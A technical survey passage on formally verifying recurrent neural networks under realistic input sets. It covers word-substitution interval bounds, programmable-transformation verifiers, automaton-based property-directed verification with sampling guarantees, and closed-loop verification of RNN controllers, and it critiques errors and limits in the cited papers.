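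All the other words in both windows come from the original sentence. The earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, from which Jia and colleagues took the idea, instead replaced one word at a time and scored each candidate in the current sentence, so earlier replacements could affect whether later ones were allowed. It could also replace the same word repeatedly, so small changes in meaning could add up. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, 19,122 of 50,000 words formed a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

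The filter scores each replacement in the original sentence, so the choices for one word don't depend on the choices for the others. A ten-word sentence with three choices per word, counting the original, has 3^10 = 59,049 versions, but the filter has to score only 20 replacements, and the ten lists of choices describe the whole input set. The film reviews in the experiments have a median of 10^31 versions.

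If the filter scored the changed sentence, separate word lists for each position could no longer specify exactly which sentences are permitted. Suppose the original is "big mistake", the candidate substitutes are "large" and "error", and the language model rejects only "large mistake". The filter then permits "big mistake", "big error" and "large error", but no pair of lists produces exactly those three. An interval verifier would use {big, large} for the first position and {mistake, error} for the second, and so include "large mistake", just as it paired a full draw in the first hour with a full draw in the second in the tank example.

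Scoring each substitute in the original sentence avoids this problem by defining a slightly different set. If the original is "big mistake", the filter removes "large", so the set excludes "large error" even though that phrase reads well. If the original is "big error", "large" and "mistake" each pass on their own, so the set includes "large mistake".

### From lists to interval bounds

To use interval propagation, the verifier computes the smallest box containing the vectors on each list. If "movie" had the one-number vector 0.1 and "film" 0.15, the box would be [0.1, 0.15]. The verifier then passes the boxes through the LSTM. Where the LSTM multiplies two varying quantities, the verifier multiplies the ends of their intervals in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. This takes less computation than fitting planes to the same products, as Ko and colleagues do,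 but gives looser bounds.

The boxes still contain points that match no word, but these points belong only to V, the verifier's calculation. The input set S remains a finite list of sentences, so any counterexample found by searching the lists is a readable sentence.

On ordinary networks the boxes are far too loose. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to suit the verifier, by minimising

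(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over the boxes),

where κ sets the weight of the second term. They begin with shrunken boxes and let them grow to full size as training proceeds. They also put a trainable layer between the stock word vectors and the boxes, which can move related words into positions that a box encloses tightly. Without this step, none of their convolutional networks (a non-recurrent design) got beyond 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

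The recurrent network tested is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the review in both directions and averages its hidden states. Using 1,000 random test reviews from the film site IMDB, Jia and colleagues measured the percentage that the network still labelled correctly after a genetic algorithm had searched for damaging replacements. This is an upper limit on the percentage that is truly robust, because the search can miss failures. They also measured the percentage that the interval bounds proved robust, which is a lower limit.

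| Training of the LSTM | Correct under attack (%) | Proved robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| With four random rewrites added per review | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Against the interval bounds | 64.7 | 63.0 |

For the last network, the true share lies between 63.0% and 64.7%, so the verifier underestimates it by at most 1.7 percentage points. For the second, it could be anywhere from zero to 33%. The convolutional network did better than the LSTM, with 74.2% proved, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's long chain of steps amplifies loose bounds. Making the convolutional network robust also lowered its accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%.

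Interval bounds can still be tight enough for verification after many steps, though. In a second experiment, an LSTM read sequences of 3 to 10 words and had to determine whether the first word equalled the last, while every word in between could change to any word in the vocabulary. After the LSTM was trained against the bounds, the verifier proved that no such change would alter its answer on any of the 1,000 test sequences. The LSTM had learned to retain the first word whatever words came in between.

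### What passing the filter guarantees

A proof of this kind covers exactly the sentences in which every replacement is a near neighbour of the original word and, when made alone in the original sentence, lowers the log-probability by at most 5. The filter does not test the sentence with all its replacements together. If the effects simply added up, ten replacements at the limit would lower the log-probability by 50, which with natural logarithms makes the sentence e^50 times less probable than the original.

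The attack produces many sentences that no reviewer would write. It replaced "till" with "unless" in "I ca n't wait till this comes out on DVD" and changed "bad cliched writing" to "wicked corny writing". The second change may also alter the label, since "wicked" can be praise. Jia and colleagues cite human judgements that such replacements preserve the label, but the judges saw sentences from Alzantot and colleagues' attack, which used a different rule.

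The filter also doesn't ensure that people write only sentences in the set. A reviewer may misspell a word, leave one out or put the same thought in another order, and the set includes none of these versions. Jia and colleagues also delete every word outside their 50,000-word vocabulary before passing the review to the network. This is reasonable, because those words have no permitted replacements and a network that relied on them could be easy to verify, but the proofs then apply only to the shortened text.

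Training covers all the neighbours of every word, and the language model narrows that set only at test time. A stricter filter would therefore raise the percentage of reviews verified even if the network stayed the same, so the figure of 63.0% can only be interpreted together with the threshold of 5.

### Deleted and repeated words

Deleting one word moves every later word forward one position, so fixed lists for each position no longer work. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) handles such changes with a verifier named ARC. The engineer writes the input set as a short program made of rules. Each rule has a condition that selects a piece of text, a function that gives its replacements, and a limit on how often the rule may apply. The language comes from *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract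 Training* and can also express insertions and swaps.

For the text "to the movie", one rule might allow deleting "to" or "the" once, and another might allow changing "movie" to "film" or "movies" once. This gives three versions of the first two words and three of the last, so the set has nine strings. Many of these strings start with the same words, and an LSTM is in the same state after reading the same words. ARC saves that state and continues from it instead of starting again.

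ARC groups the states it can share by how many words the network has read, how many words of the original those account for, and how often each rule has applied. For example, in the group with one word read, two accounted for and one deletion, the network may have skipped "to" and read "the", or read "to" and skipped "the". ARC computes both states, encloses them in one box, and then processes "movie" once for the whole box. If the states were the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12], the box would be [1, 12], which includes values that no string produces. Sharing states loses this precision but makes the method faster, because for fixed limits on the rules, the number of LSTM steps grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

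A limit such as "at most two deletions" links distant positions, but interval bounds can account for it here because the count takes only a few values and ARC keeps separate boxes for each. Finite automata extend this method to other rules. The method could even handle a filter that scores the finished sentence, though the number of boxes would grow quickly with the filter's context. If the filter used one neighbour on each side, the verifier would need a box for every combination of the last two words, which is nine when each word has three choices. With six neighbours on each side, it would need a box for every combination of the last twelve words, or 531,441.

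The test data were short film reviews from the SST2 collection. Each set permits up to two uses of each change. Stop words are common words such as "the" and "of". The sets were small enough that Zhang and colleagues could also run the LSTM on every string and find the exact share of robust reviews.

| Permitted changes | Training | Correct on unchanged text (%) | Robust, by running every string (%) | Proved by ARC (%) |
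|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, substitute synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| Delete stop words, substitute synonyms | Against ARC's bounds | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplicate words, substitute synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| Duplicate words, substitute synonyms | Against ARC's bounds | 80.2 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | Ordinary | 84.6 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
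| Delete stop words, duplicate words | Against ARC's bounds | 82.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

The ordinary networks are much more robust than ARC can prove. Most of the difference between 4.6% and 72.5% in the first pair of rows comes from how well the bounds fit the network, and only about eight points come from greater robustness. When the limits rose to five duplications and five synonyms, the largest set held about 10^10 strings, and ARC still proved 41.7% of the reviews robust. It needed 3.6 minutes on average for the whole test set.

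Zhang and colleagues also compared ARC with Ko and colleagues' verifier on 100 reviews with up to three synonyms. Ko and colleagues' verifier accepts only balls as input sets, so they used a ball wide enough to reach the farthest synonym. On the network trained against ARC's bounds, ARC proved 67% of the reviews and the ball method proved 22%, but the ball method crashed on 45%. On an ordinary network, the ball method proved 28% and ARC proved 5%, so tighter bounds can evidently outweigh a looser input set. ARC took 0.17 seconds per review and the ball method took 12.7 minutes.

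Because training uses the input set, the choice of set also affects the resulting network. On IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM trained for one synonym substitution per review labelled 87.7% of unchanged reviews correctly, compared with 76.8% for one trained by Jia and colleagues' method, which allows any number of substitutions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly rewrites the sentence many times and combines the network's answers, which avoids the need for special bounds. Its certificate applies to this combined classifier and holds with a chosen statistical confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with two synonym substitutions, SAFER certified 86.7% of reviews at the 1% significance level, while ARC certified 79.6% with proofs that have no such chance of error.

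### Networks that read their own output

A decoder is a network that generates a sequence, such as a caption or a translation. After the first step, each input is the vector of the word the decoder has just produced. The network's weights therefore determine which words may follow which, so only the starting point needs an input set.

Wang and colleagues use this to verify a limit on caption length. In their example, a convolutional network turns an image into a vector, and a small recurrent network with ReLU units then writes the highest-scoring symbol at each step (greedy decoding) until it produces an end symbol. The input set contains all images in which each pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, differs from a given image by at most r. The property to verify is that the end symbol appears within K steps.

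They write the whole process as a MILP. The ReLUs take the usual binary variables, and the new part is the choice of symbol. Let o_y be the score of symbol y, with lower bound l_y, and let u be the largest upper bound on any score. Each symbol gets a binary variable δ_y, and the constraints are

m ≥ o_y and m ≤ o_y + (u − l_y)(1 − δ_y) for every y, and the δ_y add up to 1.

The first constraint makes m at least as large as every score. The second makes m no larger than the score of the one symbol with δ_y = 1, so that symbol must have the highest score. The next input is the sum of all δ_y·e_y, where e_y is the vector of symbol y, so it equals the vector of the chosen symbol. The solver can therefore feed the network only real symbols, in an order the network itself would produce. A box around all the symbol vectors would not enforce either restriction.

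At each of the K steps, the solver then subtracts the end symbol's score from the highest score among the other symbols, and it searches for the image that maximises the smallest of these differences. If the maximum is positive, another symbol outscores the end symbol at every step, so the image's caption is too long, while a negative maximum proves that no such image exists.

The test images showed one to three handwritten digits in a row, and the caption was the list of digits. The solver checked whether a changed image could produce a longer list than the correct one. With 30 minutes per image, it proved that small changes could not do this. When larger changes were allowed, it often ran out of time and left many images undecided. Some of these larger changes did lengthen the list. An image of "6 1" was captioned "6 1 1" after changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, and an image of "3" was captioned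 "3 3 5 3" after changes of at most 0.25.

Wang and colleagues attacked their larger captioning network, which uses an LSTM, but did not verify it. Approximate bounds apply to LSTM decoders, but *STR-Cert* (2024) reports that the bounds weaken with every symbol written in programs that read text in photographs. As the permitted change to the image grew, the share of images with a proof fell faster for LSTM decoders than for a model that predicts all characters in parallel.

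### Regions around whole sentences

Some verifiers work with a single vector for the whole sentence. A large pretrained model computes the vector, and the proof covers only a small classifier that takes it as input. Such classifiers aren't recurrent, but work on them has gone furthest in measuring how verified regions relate to real text. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap in *NLP Verification* (2024; journal version 2026).

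The gap is more serious here than in Jia and colleagues' method, because the input set is now the region itself, not a list of sentences. To measure what the regions cover, Casadio and colleagues generate new variants of known sentences and calculate the percentage whose vectors fall inside verified regions, which they call generalisability. Small balls are easier to verify than large ones but contain fewer variants. Both verification and generalisability improve when they alter a sentence in several ways and draw a rotated box around the resulting vectors. For example, the box for "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" encloses seven points, one for the original sentence and six for altered versions. The safeNLP benchmark in the yearly verification contest, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, uses boxes of this kind in 30 dimensions.

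Generalisability also has a weakness, because programs write the variants it counts and can change their meaning. One rewriting model turned a question about whether the speaker was human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the region includes that sentence, a proof guarantees the wrong answer to it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and recommend reporting such errors beside the share of regions verified.

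In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied boxes to three classifiers that detect toxic text. They drew each box around the vectors that a classifier computes for known toxic examples just before its final step. That step is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so the lowest score in the box can be computed exactly by taking, for each coordinate, the end of the interval that contributes less to the sum. Every box contained a point that the classifier would pass as harmless, even at a threshold low enough to catch every toxic text in the evaluation set.

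Kezins and colleagues interpret these points as holes in the classifiers' safety, but the formula sets every coordinate to its worst value at once, and there may be no text that produces that combination. The boxes also fit the toxic texts unevenly. A single box built from 9,900 examples for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, contained only 23% of 100 new toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues say they cannot convert a failing vector back into a prompt, so there is no direct way to tell a real hole from a spurious counterexample.

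## Symbol sequences described by finite automata

Some recurrent networks read symbols from a short fixed list, such as the messages in a server log, the commands sent to a device or the four letters of DNA. The order of the symbols is then often what makes a sequence infeasible. For example, a program can't close a file that it hasn't opened. A finite automaton can express such a rule, but a separate list of permitted symbols for each position, like the word lists for film reviews, cannot.

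A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q_0, a set F of accepting states, and a function δ that gives the next state for every state and symbol. It reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. The strings that an automaton A accepts form its language, L(A). A set of strings is regular if it is the language of some DFA. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states gives an automaton for the complement, which contains all the other strings. Running two automata side by side and tracking the pair of states gives an automaton for the union or intersection of their languages, depending on which pairs count as accepting.

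A recurrent network R with a yes-or-no output also has a language L(R), the set of strings for which it outputs yes. This language need not be regular, so in general a finite automaton can only approximate it.

### Adding feasibility to the question

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, ask whether L(R) ⊆ L(A), where the automaton A is the specification. In other words, does the specification allow every string that the network accepts? (To check that the network accepts everything it should, they invert its output and ask the same kind of question.)

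This question covers all strings, feasible or not. If a second automaton C accepts exactly the feasible strings, the constrained question is

L(R) ∩ L(C) ⊆ L(A).

A string violates this if it is in L(R) and L(C) but not in L(A). Now consider the question

L(R) ⊆ L(A) ∪ (complement of L(C)).

A string in L(R) violates this inclusion if it is in neither of the sets on the right, which means it is in L(C) but not in L(A). The same strings therefore violate both inclusions. The right-hand side is a regular language, and an automaton B with at most |Q_A| × |Q_C| states recognizes it. A tool built for plain inclusion can therefore check inclusion under the constraint if the engineer gives it B as the specification.

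Suppose a network reads a valve's log of "open" and "close" symbols and raises an alarm if the valve has been left open. The specification A accepts the strings that end in "open", so the property is that the network raises no false alarms. The valve starts shut, so the symbols must alternate, beginning with "open". C needs the three states "shut", "open" and "impossible". A symbol out of turn moves C to "impossible", where it stays, and C accepts in the other two states. B has the same three states but rejects only in "shut", so it rejects the empty log, "open close", "open close open close" and so on, which are the feasible logs after which an alarm would be false.

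Suppose the network has learned to raise the alarm after any odd number of symbols, which is correct for every feasible log. If the inputs are unrestricted, the property fails because the network also raises the alarm on "close", a spurious counterexample. The property holds when B specifies the feasible inputs.

Some feasible sets are not regular. For example, no finite automaton can check that the tags in an XML document are properly nested if the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. An automaton can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues give this condition as an example of a specification. The condition would also be a safe choice for C, because every valid document satisfies it, as do some invalid ones.

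### Learning an automaton from the network

Property-directed verification, the method of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a regular language by asking questions. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton has exactly the right language and, if not, requests a string on which the two differ. Running the network answers a membership query, but nothing can answer an equivalence query exactly, so the method replaces it with a model checker and a random test. It works as follows:

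1. L* runs the network on various strings until it has enough answers to build a hypothesis automaton H.
2. The model checker determines exactly whether L(H) ⊆ L(A). If not, it returns a string that H accepts and A rejects.
3. The method runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the string is a real violation and the search ends. Otherwise H was wrong about the network, and L* uses the string to refine H.
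4. If L(H) ⊆ L(A), the method draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such string to refine H. If there are none, the method reports that the property holds.

On the valve network, L* first tries the empty string, "open" and "close", and the network raises an alarm for the last two. L* then tries "open open" and "open close", which raise no alarm, and builds a two-state H that accepts strings of odd length. With A as the specification, the model checker might return "close" as a violation, which running the network confirms. With B, the model checker finds no violation and the random test finds no difference between H and the network, so the method reports that the property holds.

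The random test is enough because H already satisfies the specification when the test runs. H therefore rejects any string that the network accepts in violation of A, so violations are at most as probable as disagreements between H and the network. This is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof, so the method isn't sound in the sense used for bound propagation. It also may never finish, since L* can keep refining H forever if the network's language isn't regular. But it needs no access to the weights and doesn't limit the length of the strings.

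### How many random strings to draw

The guarantee has two parameters. With probability at least 1 − γ, the chance that a random string is a violation is below ε. Hoeffding's inequality states that the share of violations among n independent strings differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to γ gives

n = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²).

The first version of the work, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020), instead gives log(2/ε)/(2γ²), which swaps the two parameters. The conference version, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, and the 2022 journal version give the correct formula in the algorithm, but the journal version's proof still contains the swapped one. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the correct formula gives 18,445 strings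 and the swapped one only 1,060. The experiments always set ε = γ, so the error doesn't affect their results.

Hoeffding's number is larger than necessary, because the test passes only if it finds no violation at all. If violations have probability ε or more, n strings all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). So ln(1/γ)/ε strings are enough, or 300 in the example. However, the method repeats the test after each refinement, and every repetition is another chance to pass by luck. For this reason, the implementation uses a formula of Angluin's and draws

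(1/ε) × (ln(1/γ) + (k + 1) ln 2)

strings after k earlier tests. This halves the permitted failure probability each time, so the total stays below γ.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their method with two others. Plain sampling runs the network on random strings and checks each result against the specification. Extract-then-check uses L* to approximate the whole network before running the model checker. They generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM on each until it classified more than 95% of its training strings correctly. The specifications were the same automata with extra accepting states, which gave 138 test cases. Each run had a ten-minute limit and used ε = γ = 0.0005.

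| Method | Mean time (s) | Cases with a violation found | Mean length of violation | Mean number of network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract-then-check | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extract-then-check did worst. Its automata had 319 states on average, while those built by the property-directed method had 26, because that method can stop as soon as a rough H leads to a real violation. Plain sampling found the most violations, so the property-directed method missed at least 13.

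The times are harder to compare. As described, plain sampling uses Hoeffding's number, which is 16.6 million strings at these settings, while the other two methods use Angluin's formula, which starts at about 16,600. At its average of about 3,100 network runs per second, plain sampling would have needed about an hour and a half to report that a property holds. Some of the other methods' speed advantage may therefore come from the formula rather than from learning an automaton.

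The learned automaton H can also reveal a pattern behind a violation. In one case the violation was "abcee", and H returned to the same state after reading "abce". Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated "abce" up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 violations.

In a second experiment, they trained seven networks to recognize chains of contact between people, using records of who met whom in places such as hospitals and schools. The specification required each person in a chain to have met the next one at some time. The property-directed method took 0.41 seconds on average, and extract-then-check took 656 seconds. In every network, both methods found a violation of length two, a chain of two people who had never met.

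But the valid chains in the training data had between 5 and 15 people. If the networks will only receive chains of those lengths, all of these violations are spurious. Plain sampling found seven violations, with lengths from 2 to 71, and only two of them fall in that range. An automaton C that counts the people in a chain would exclude violations outside the range, and the search could then continue until it found one of a realistic length or ran out of time.

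### Guarantees that depend on which strings are drawn

Only one of the 1,024 valve logs of length 10 is feasible, "open close" repeated five times. Suppose the network gives a false alarm on that log and is right on all the others. It is then wrong on about 0.1% of logs drawn uniformly from the 1,024. A certificate that allows 1% error therefore permits an error on the only log of that length that the valve can produce.

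Adding C to the question doesn't fix this, because C only determines which violations the method ignores, and almost all the strings in the random test are still infeasible. With ε = γ = 0.01, a single test of 461 strings would miss the false alarm 64% of the time. L* doesn't help either, because the network behaves correctly on the short strings that L* tries first. To limit the error to 1% of *feasible* logs of length 10, the tolerance would have to be 0.01/1,024, which requires about 470,000 strings. Length 20 requires about 480 million. Running the network once on the feasible log would show whether it raises a false alarm.

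By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw strings of varying length. At each step the string ends with probability p and otherwise gains a random symbol, so the average length is 1/p − 1. If the average length is 10, the feasible valve logs of eight or more symbols have a combined probability of about 0.03%. This is below the 0.05% tolerance in their experiments, so a certificate at that level would not restrict the network's behavior on any of these logs.

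They also compared three ways of sampling strings on the same 138 cases, with a limit of five minutes. The property-directed method found violations in 94 cases with default sampling, in 109 when it drew strings using H, and in only 30 when it searched for strings that the network classified by only a narrow margin.

The problem is most severe in their robustness tests, where an automaton does define the input set. For a given string that the network accepts, the automaton accepts the neighbourhood of all strings within r changes of it, and the property is that the network accepts them all too. They call the network ε-robust if the probability that a random string is in the neighbourhood and the network rejects it is below ε. For a string of 50 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, about 2.4 million of the 2^50 strings of that length are within five substitutions. Under the default distribution,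 the whole neighbourhood has a probability of at most two in a billion. Every network is therefore ε-robust for ε = 0.01, even one that rejects the entire neighbourhood.

The two sampling methods they used for comparison in these tests drew strings from the neighbourhood itself, which gives ε a useful meaning. One changed the original string at random, and the other used an algorithm by Bernardi and Giménez that draws strings of a given length uniformly from the language of any automaton. The same algorithm could draw feasible strings from C, and ε would then limit the share of feasible strings on which the network fails. But it would give every feasible string of the same length equal probability, and a real valve may produce a few sequences most of the time. To estimate how often the network will fail in use, the test strings have to come from recordings.

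A verifier can also use C in a proof for a fixed horizon. The verifier ARC keeps a separate box of hidden states for each count of word changes. A verifier could likewise keep one for each state of C and discard the box for "impossible". At every step of the valve example, only one feasible log remains, so its box contains a single hidden state and the bounds are exact up to rounding.

### Learning only the violations

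Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L* to learn the set of violations directly, instead of the network's language. To answer a membership query, they run the network on the string and check the string against the property. The answer is yes if the network accepts the string and the property forbids it. Feasibility is one more condition, so the set to learn becomes

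L(R) ∩ L(C) ∩ (complement of L(A)).

The property and the feasibility rule can each be any program that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string, including another neural network, so neither has to be an automaton. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) extends the guarantee to any combination of such conditions, without using a model checker.

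Suppose the valve network is broken and raises the alarm on every log. The violations are then the empty log, "open close", "open close open close" and so on. L* finds the empty log with its first query. Its first hypothesis has two states and treats "open" and "close" alike, because neither is a violation by itself, so it wrongly accepts "close close". Once the random test finds such an error, L* finds that "open close" is a violation but "close close" is not, and gives "open" and "close" separate states. The final automaton has three states and shows an engineer that the false alarm comes after every complete cycle. Mayr and colleagues work through this run with the letters a and b.

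If the learned automaton accepts any string, a violation exists, because L* creates an accepting state only after some query has returned yes, and that query is a real run of the network. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes the random test, then with confidence at least 1 − δ, a random string is a violation with probability at most ε. The user limits the number of states to guarantee that the algorithm stops. If the algorithm reaches this limit while the automaton still disagrees with some sampled strings, a weaker bound applies. For example, five disagreements in a sample of 600 raise a bound of 1% to more than 5%.

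Mayr and colleagues tested a network trained on sequences of actions from a cruise controller, where a brake action may occur only after the driver has accelerated. Learning the violations always gave an empty automaton in less than a second. Extracting an automaton for the whole network took between 12 seconds and the limit of 200 seconds, and five of the seven automata it produced violated the property. The network rejected every counterexample from these automata, and two million further random sequences for each automaton revealed no real violation. These counterexamples are spurious because the network never made the reported error, whereas the valve log "close" is spurious because no valve produces it, even though the valve network does raise an alarm on it.

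Learning all of a network's violations can take longer than extracting an automaton from the network. On a model of a shopping website with deliberate errors in its training data, extraction took 8 to 36 seconds on average, and learning the violations took 103 to 428 seconds. But the first violation of the rule against buying from an empty cart appeared within four seconds on average.

Another network predicts which of 29 message types comes next in the logs of a distributed file system. It classifies a log as normal if the predicted probability of the whole log exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁷. On 33,600 test logs, it never classified an abnormal one as normal. Yet Mayr and colleagues found that it accepts logs containing message types that never appear in the normal training logs. The paths they point to in the learned automaton are two messages long.

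These violations may be partly due to the length of the logs, because a log's probability is a product with one factor per message. Even a network that assigned equal probability to all 29 message types would give every four-message log a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and so classify it as normal. The network was trained on windows of ten messages, so repeating the check with a C that accepts only ten-message logs would show whether the error also occurs at that length.

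A positive result can be misleading in the same way. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to recognize a short section called the TATA box in human DNA, and tested it on up to 105,967 random strings of 50 letters. They found no accepted string without the required majority of A's and T's. But a network that rejected every random string would also pass this test, regardless of how it classified human DNA.

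### When the judge is also a learned model

So far, someone has written down the automaton C. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, propose extracting an automaton from a network when nobody knows the true rule. They run the network on many strings, group the hidden states it passes through into K clusters, and treat each cluster as a state. They then keep the most frequent transitions and simplify the result. (Researchers also extract finite controllers from agents in this way.)

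The automaton serves as an oracle in a robustness test, because changing one symbol of a string may change its correct label. For each string that the network and the automaton both accept, the test checks every string within one insertion, deletion or substitution. It counts a failure if the network rejects an altered string that the automaton still accepts.

In the reported tests, the oracle was the true automaton for each of three simple grammars, although the printed algorithm names an extracted one. Any disagreement with the oracle was therefore a real error by the network. The strings had 200 symbols, far more than the training strings. Most networks had few failures or none. The exception was an Elman network, the simplest recurrent type, on a grammar in which an even number of 0s must follow any odd run of 1s. For 96% of the strings in this grammar, the network wrongly rejected at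 least one altered version.

The result would mean less if the automaton were extracted from a network, because extraction can produce the wrong automaton. Wang and colleagues ran 130 extractions for each of seven grammars on the type of network that worked best. They recovered the exact automaton 75% of the time on average, but only 50% of the time for the grammar just described. Even an accurate network can yield an unfaithful automaton. After they mislabelled four training strings, one network still classified 99% of the test strings correctly, but the automaton extracted from it matched its classifications on only 40%.

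Better extraction wouldn't solve the underlying problem if the automaton comes from the network under test. Every failure is a disagreement between the network and its own approximation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how faithful the automaton is. A perfect extraction would produce no failures, however wrong the network was. Perfect extraction from the valve network would produce the two-state automaton for odd lengths, which, like the network, treats "close" as a correct alarm.

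Extracting C from a second network avoids this, but the two networks may have the same gaps if they learned from the same recordings. For example, if the recordings contain no emergency shutdowns, the second network may classify shutdown sequences as infeasible, and the first may handle them badly because it was not trained on any. Verification would then miss these failures, as with the tank limit that was too low. A learned classifier of hidden states can cause the same problem.

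The network's probability of failure in use can be bounded without knowing the true rule. Let η be the probability that C rejects a feasible string, and ε the probability that C accepts a feasible string and the network fails on it, both measured on strings as they occur in use. Failures on strings that C accepts have probability ε, and failures on strings that C rejects have probability at most η, so the total probability of failure is at most ε + η.

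An engineer can bound η using recordings that were not used to train either network. If C accepts all of 1,000 independent recordings, η is at most 0.46% with 99% confidence, by the same calculation as for the random test. If C rejects some of them, the engineer can add those sequences to C and repeat the check on new recordings.

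## Inputs produced by a model of the environment

When a network controls a system, each of its actions affects its next input. If the network pushes a cart to the right, for example, the next reading shows the cart further right. The feasible input sequences therefore depend on the network's weights, and retraining the network changes which sequences are feasible. Word lists and automata don't suit such a network, because they describe the same sequences whatever the network does.

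The engineer can instead describe how the environment responds to any action and let this description generate the sequences. Akintunde and colleagues use a set of states, a set I of starting states, an observation function o and a transition function τ. From a starting state s_1 in I, the network and its environment form a closed loop:

x_t = o(s_t), h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1}), a_t = g(h_t), s_{t+1} = τ(s_t, a_t).

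Here x_t is the network's input as before, a_t is its action, and g is its output layer. The input set contains every sequence that these equations produce from some state in I. An observation may omit part of the state. For example, if it includes a pendulum's angle but not its speed, the network needs memory to infer the speed from successive angles.

With one starting state and a predictable environment, the loop produces only one input sequence, so running the network once is enough to check it. Verification is needed when I contains many states or the environment is unpredictable. Hosseini and colleagues model unpredictable environments by letting τ return a set of possible next states, such as one for each wind strength. They also allow several networks to act in the same environment.

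The water tank from the introduction fits this form. The state is the amount of water left, which starts at 4. Each hour the plant draws an amount x_t, which can't exceed what is left, and the level falls by x_t. These rules imply the limit x_1 + x_2 ≤ 4 and the limits for any longer horizon.

### Unrolling the controller at every step

The action at step n depends on all n observations so far. Akintunde and colleagues' tool, RNSVerify, therefore unrolls the network again for every step, first over one observation, then over two, and so on. Verifying eight steps requires 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent step. The tool combines these copies with the constraints for o and τ in a single MILP.

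Both unrolling methods described in the introduction carry observations through the layers. "Input on Start" multiplies them by W_x first, while "Input on Demand" carries them raw. The test used a network with 16 hidden neurons that balanced a pendulum by reading its angle and angular velocity, so each waiting observation took up 16 numbers per layer with Input on Start and two with Input on Demand. Over eight steps, the MILP had 11,130 variables with Input on Start and 4,970 with Input on Demand. Answering one question took 693 seconds with the first method and 0.7 seconds with the second.

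The pendulum starts up to π/64 radians to the right of vertical and may be moving further right. The property is that after n steps the pendulum is no more than ε to the left of vertical. For n = 3 and ε = π/70, or 0.0449 radians, RNSVerify returned a counterexample in which the pendulum starts upright, the network pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left.

This exceeds the limit by only about 0.001, and RNSVerify replaces the pendulum's real equations with a feed-forward ReLU network that Akintunde and colleagues trained to imitate them. The result can be checked against the simulator, which at each step adds 0.05(15 sin θ + 3a) to the angular velocity v, and then 0.05v to the angle θ. Three pushes of a = −1 give angles of −0.0075, −0.0228 and −0.0464. The failure is therefore real, provided that the agent's network outputs the same pushes for these slightly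 different values.

### Carrying the hidden state forward

Unrolling the network again at every step repeats work, because h_t already contains everything the network retains from earlier observations. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, represent h_t with MILP variables and link them to those for h_{t−1}. The number of variables then grows linearly with the number of steps, and eight steps need eight copies of the recurrent step instead of 36. Hosseini and colleagues call this recursive MILP and extend it to several agents.

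Before using the MILP, they try a faster method, bound propagation through time, which encloses the environment's state and the network's hidden state in a box and computes a new box at every step. For the tank, the box after the first hour includes a hidden state of 2 with 4 units left, although the tank must have lost 2 units to produce that hidden state. The bound on h_2 is therefore 5 again instead of 4. Even when the model of the environment defines the input set exactly, a verifier that uses boxes does not track how past inputs limit the next one.

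The printed algorithm also contains an error in its final test. To prove c·s ≤ d for every state s in a box, it checks only the corner with all the lowest values and the corner with all the highest. This works for a limit on one quantity, but not for a limit on the difference between two. In the unit square, s_1 − s_2 is 0 at both of these corners but 1 at the point (1, 0). The error doesn't appear to affect the reported experiments, because those settled by bound propagation alone concern a single angle.

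When bound propagation is inconclusive, its bounds still remove binary variables from the MILP, as described in the introduction. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

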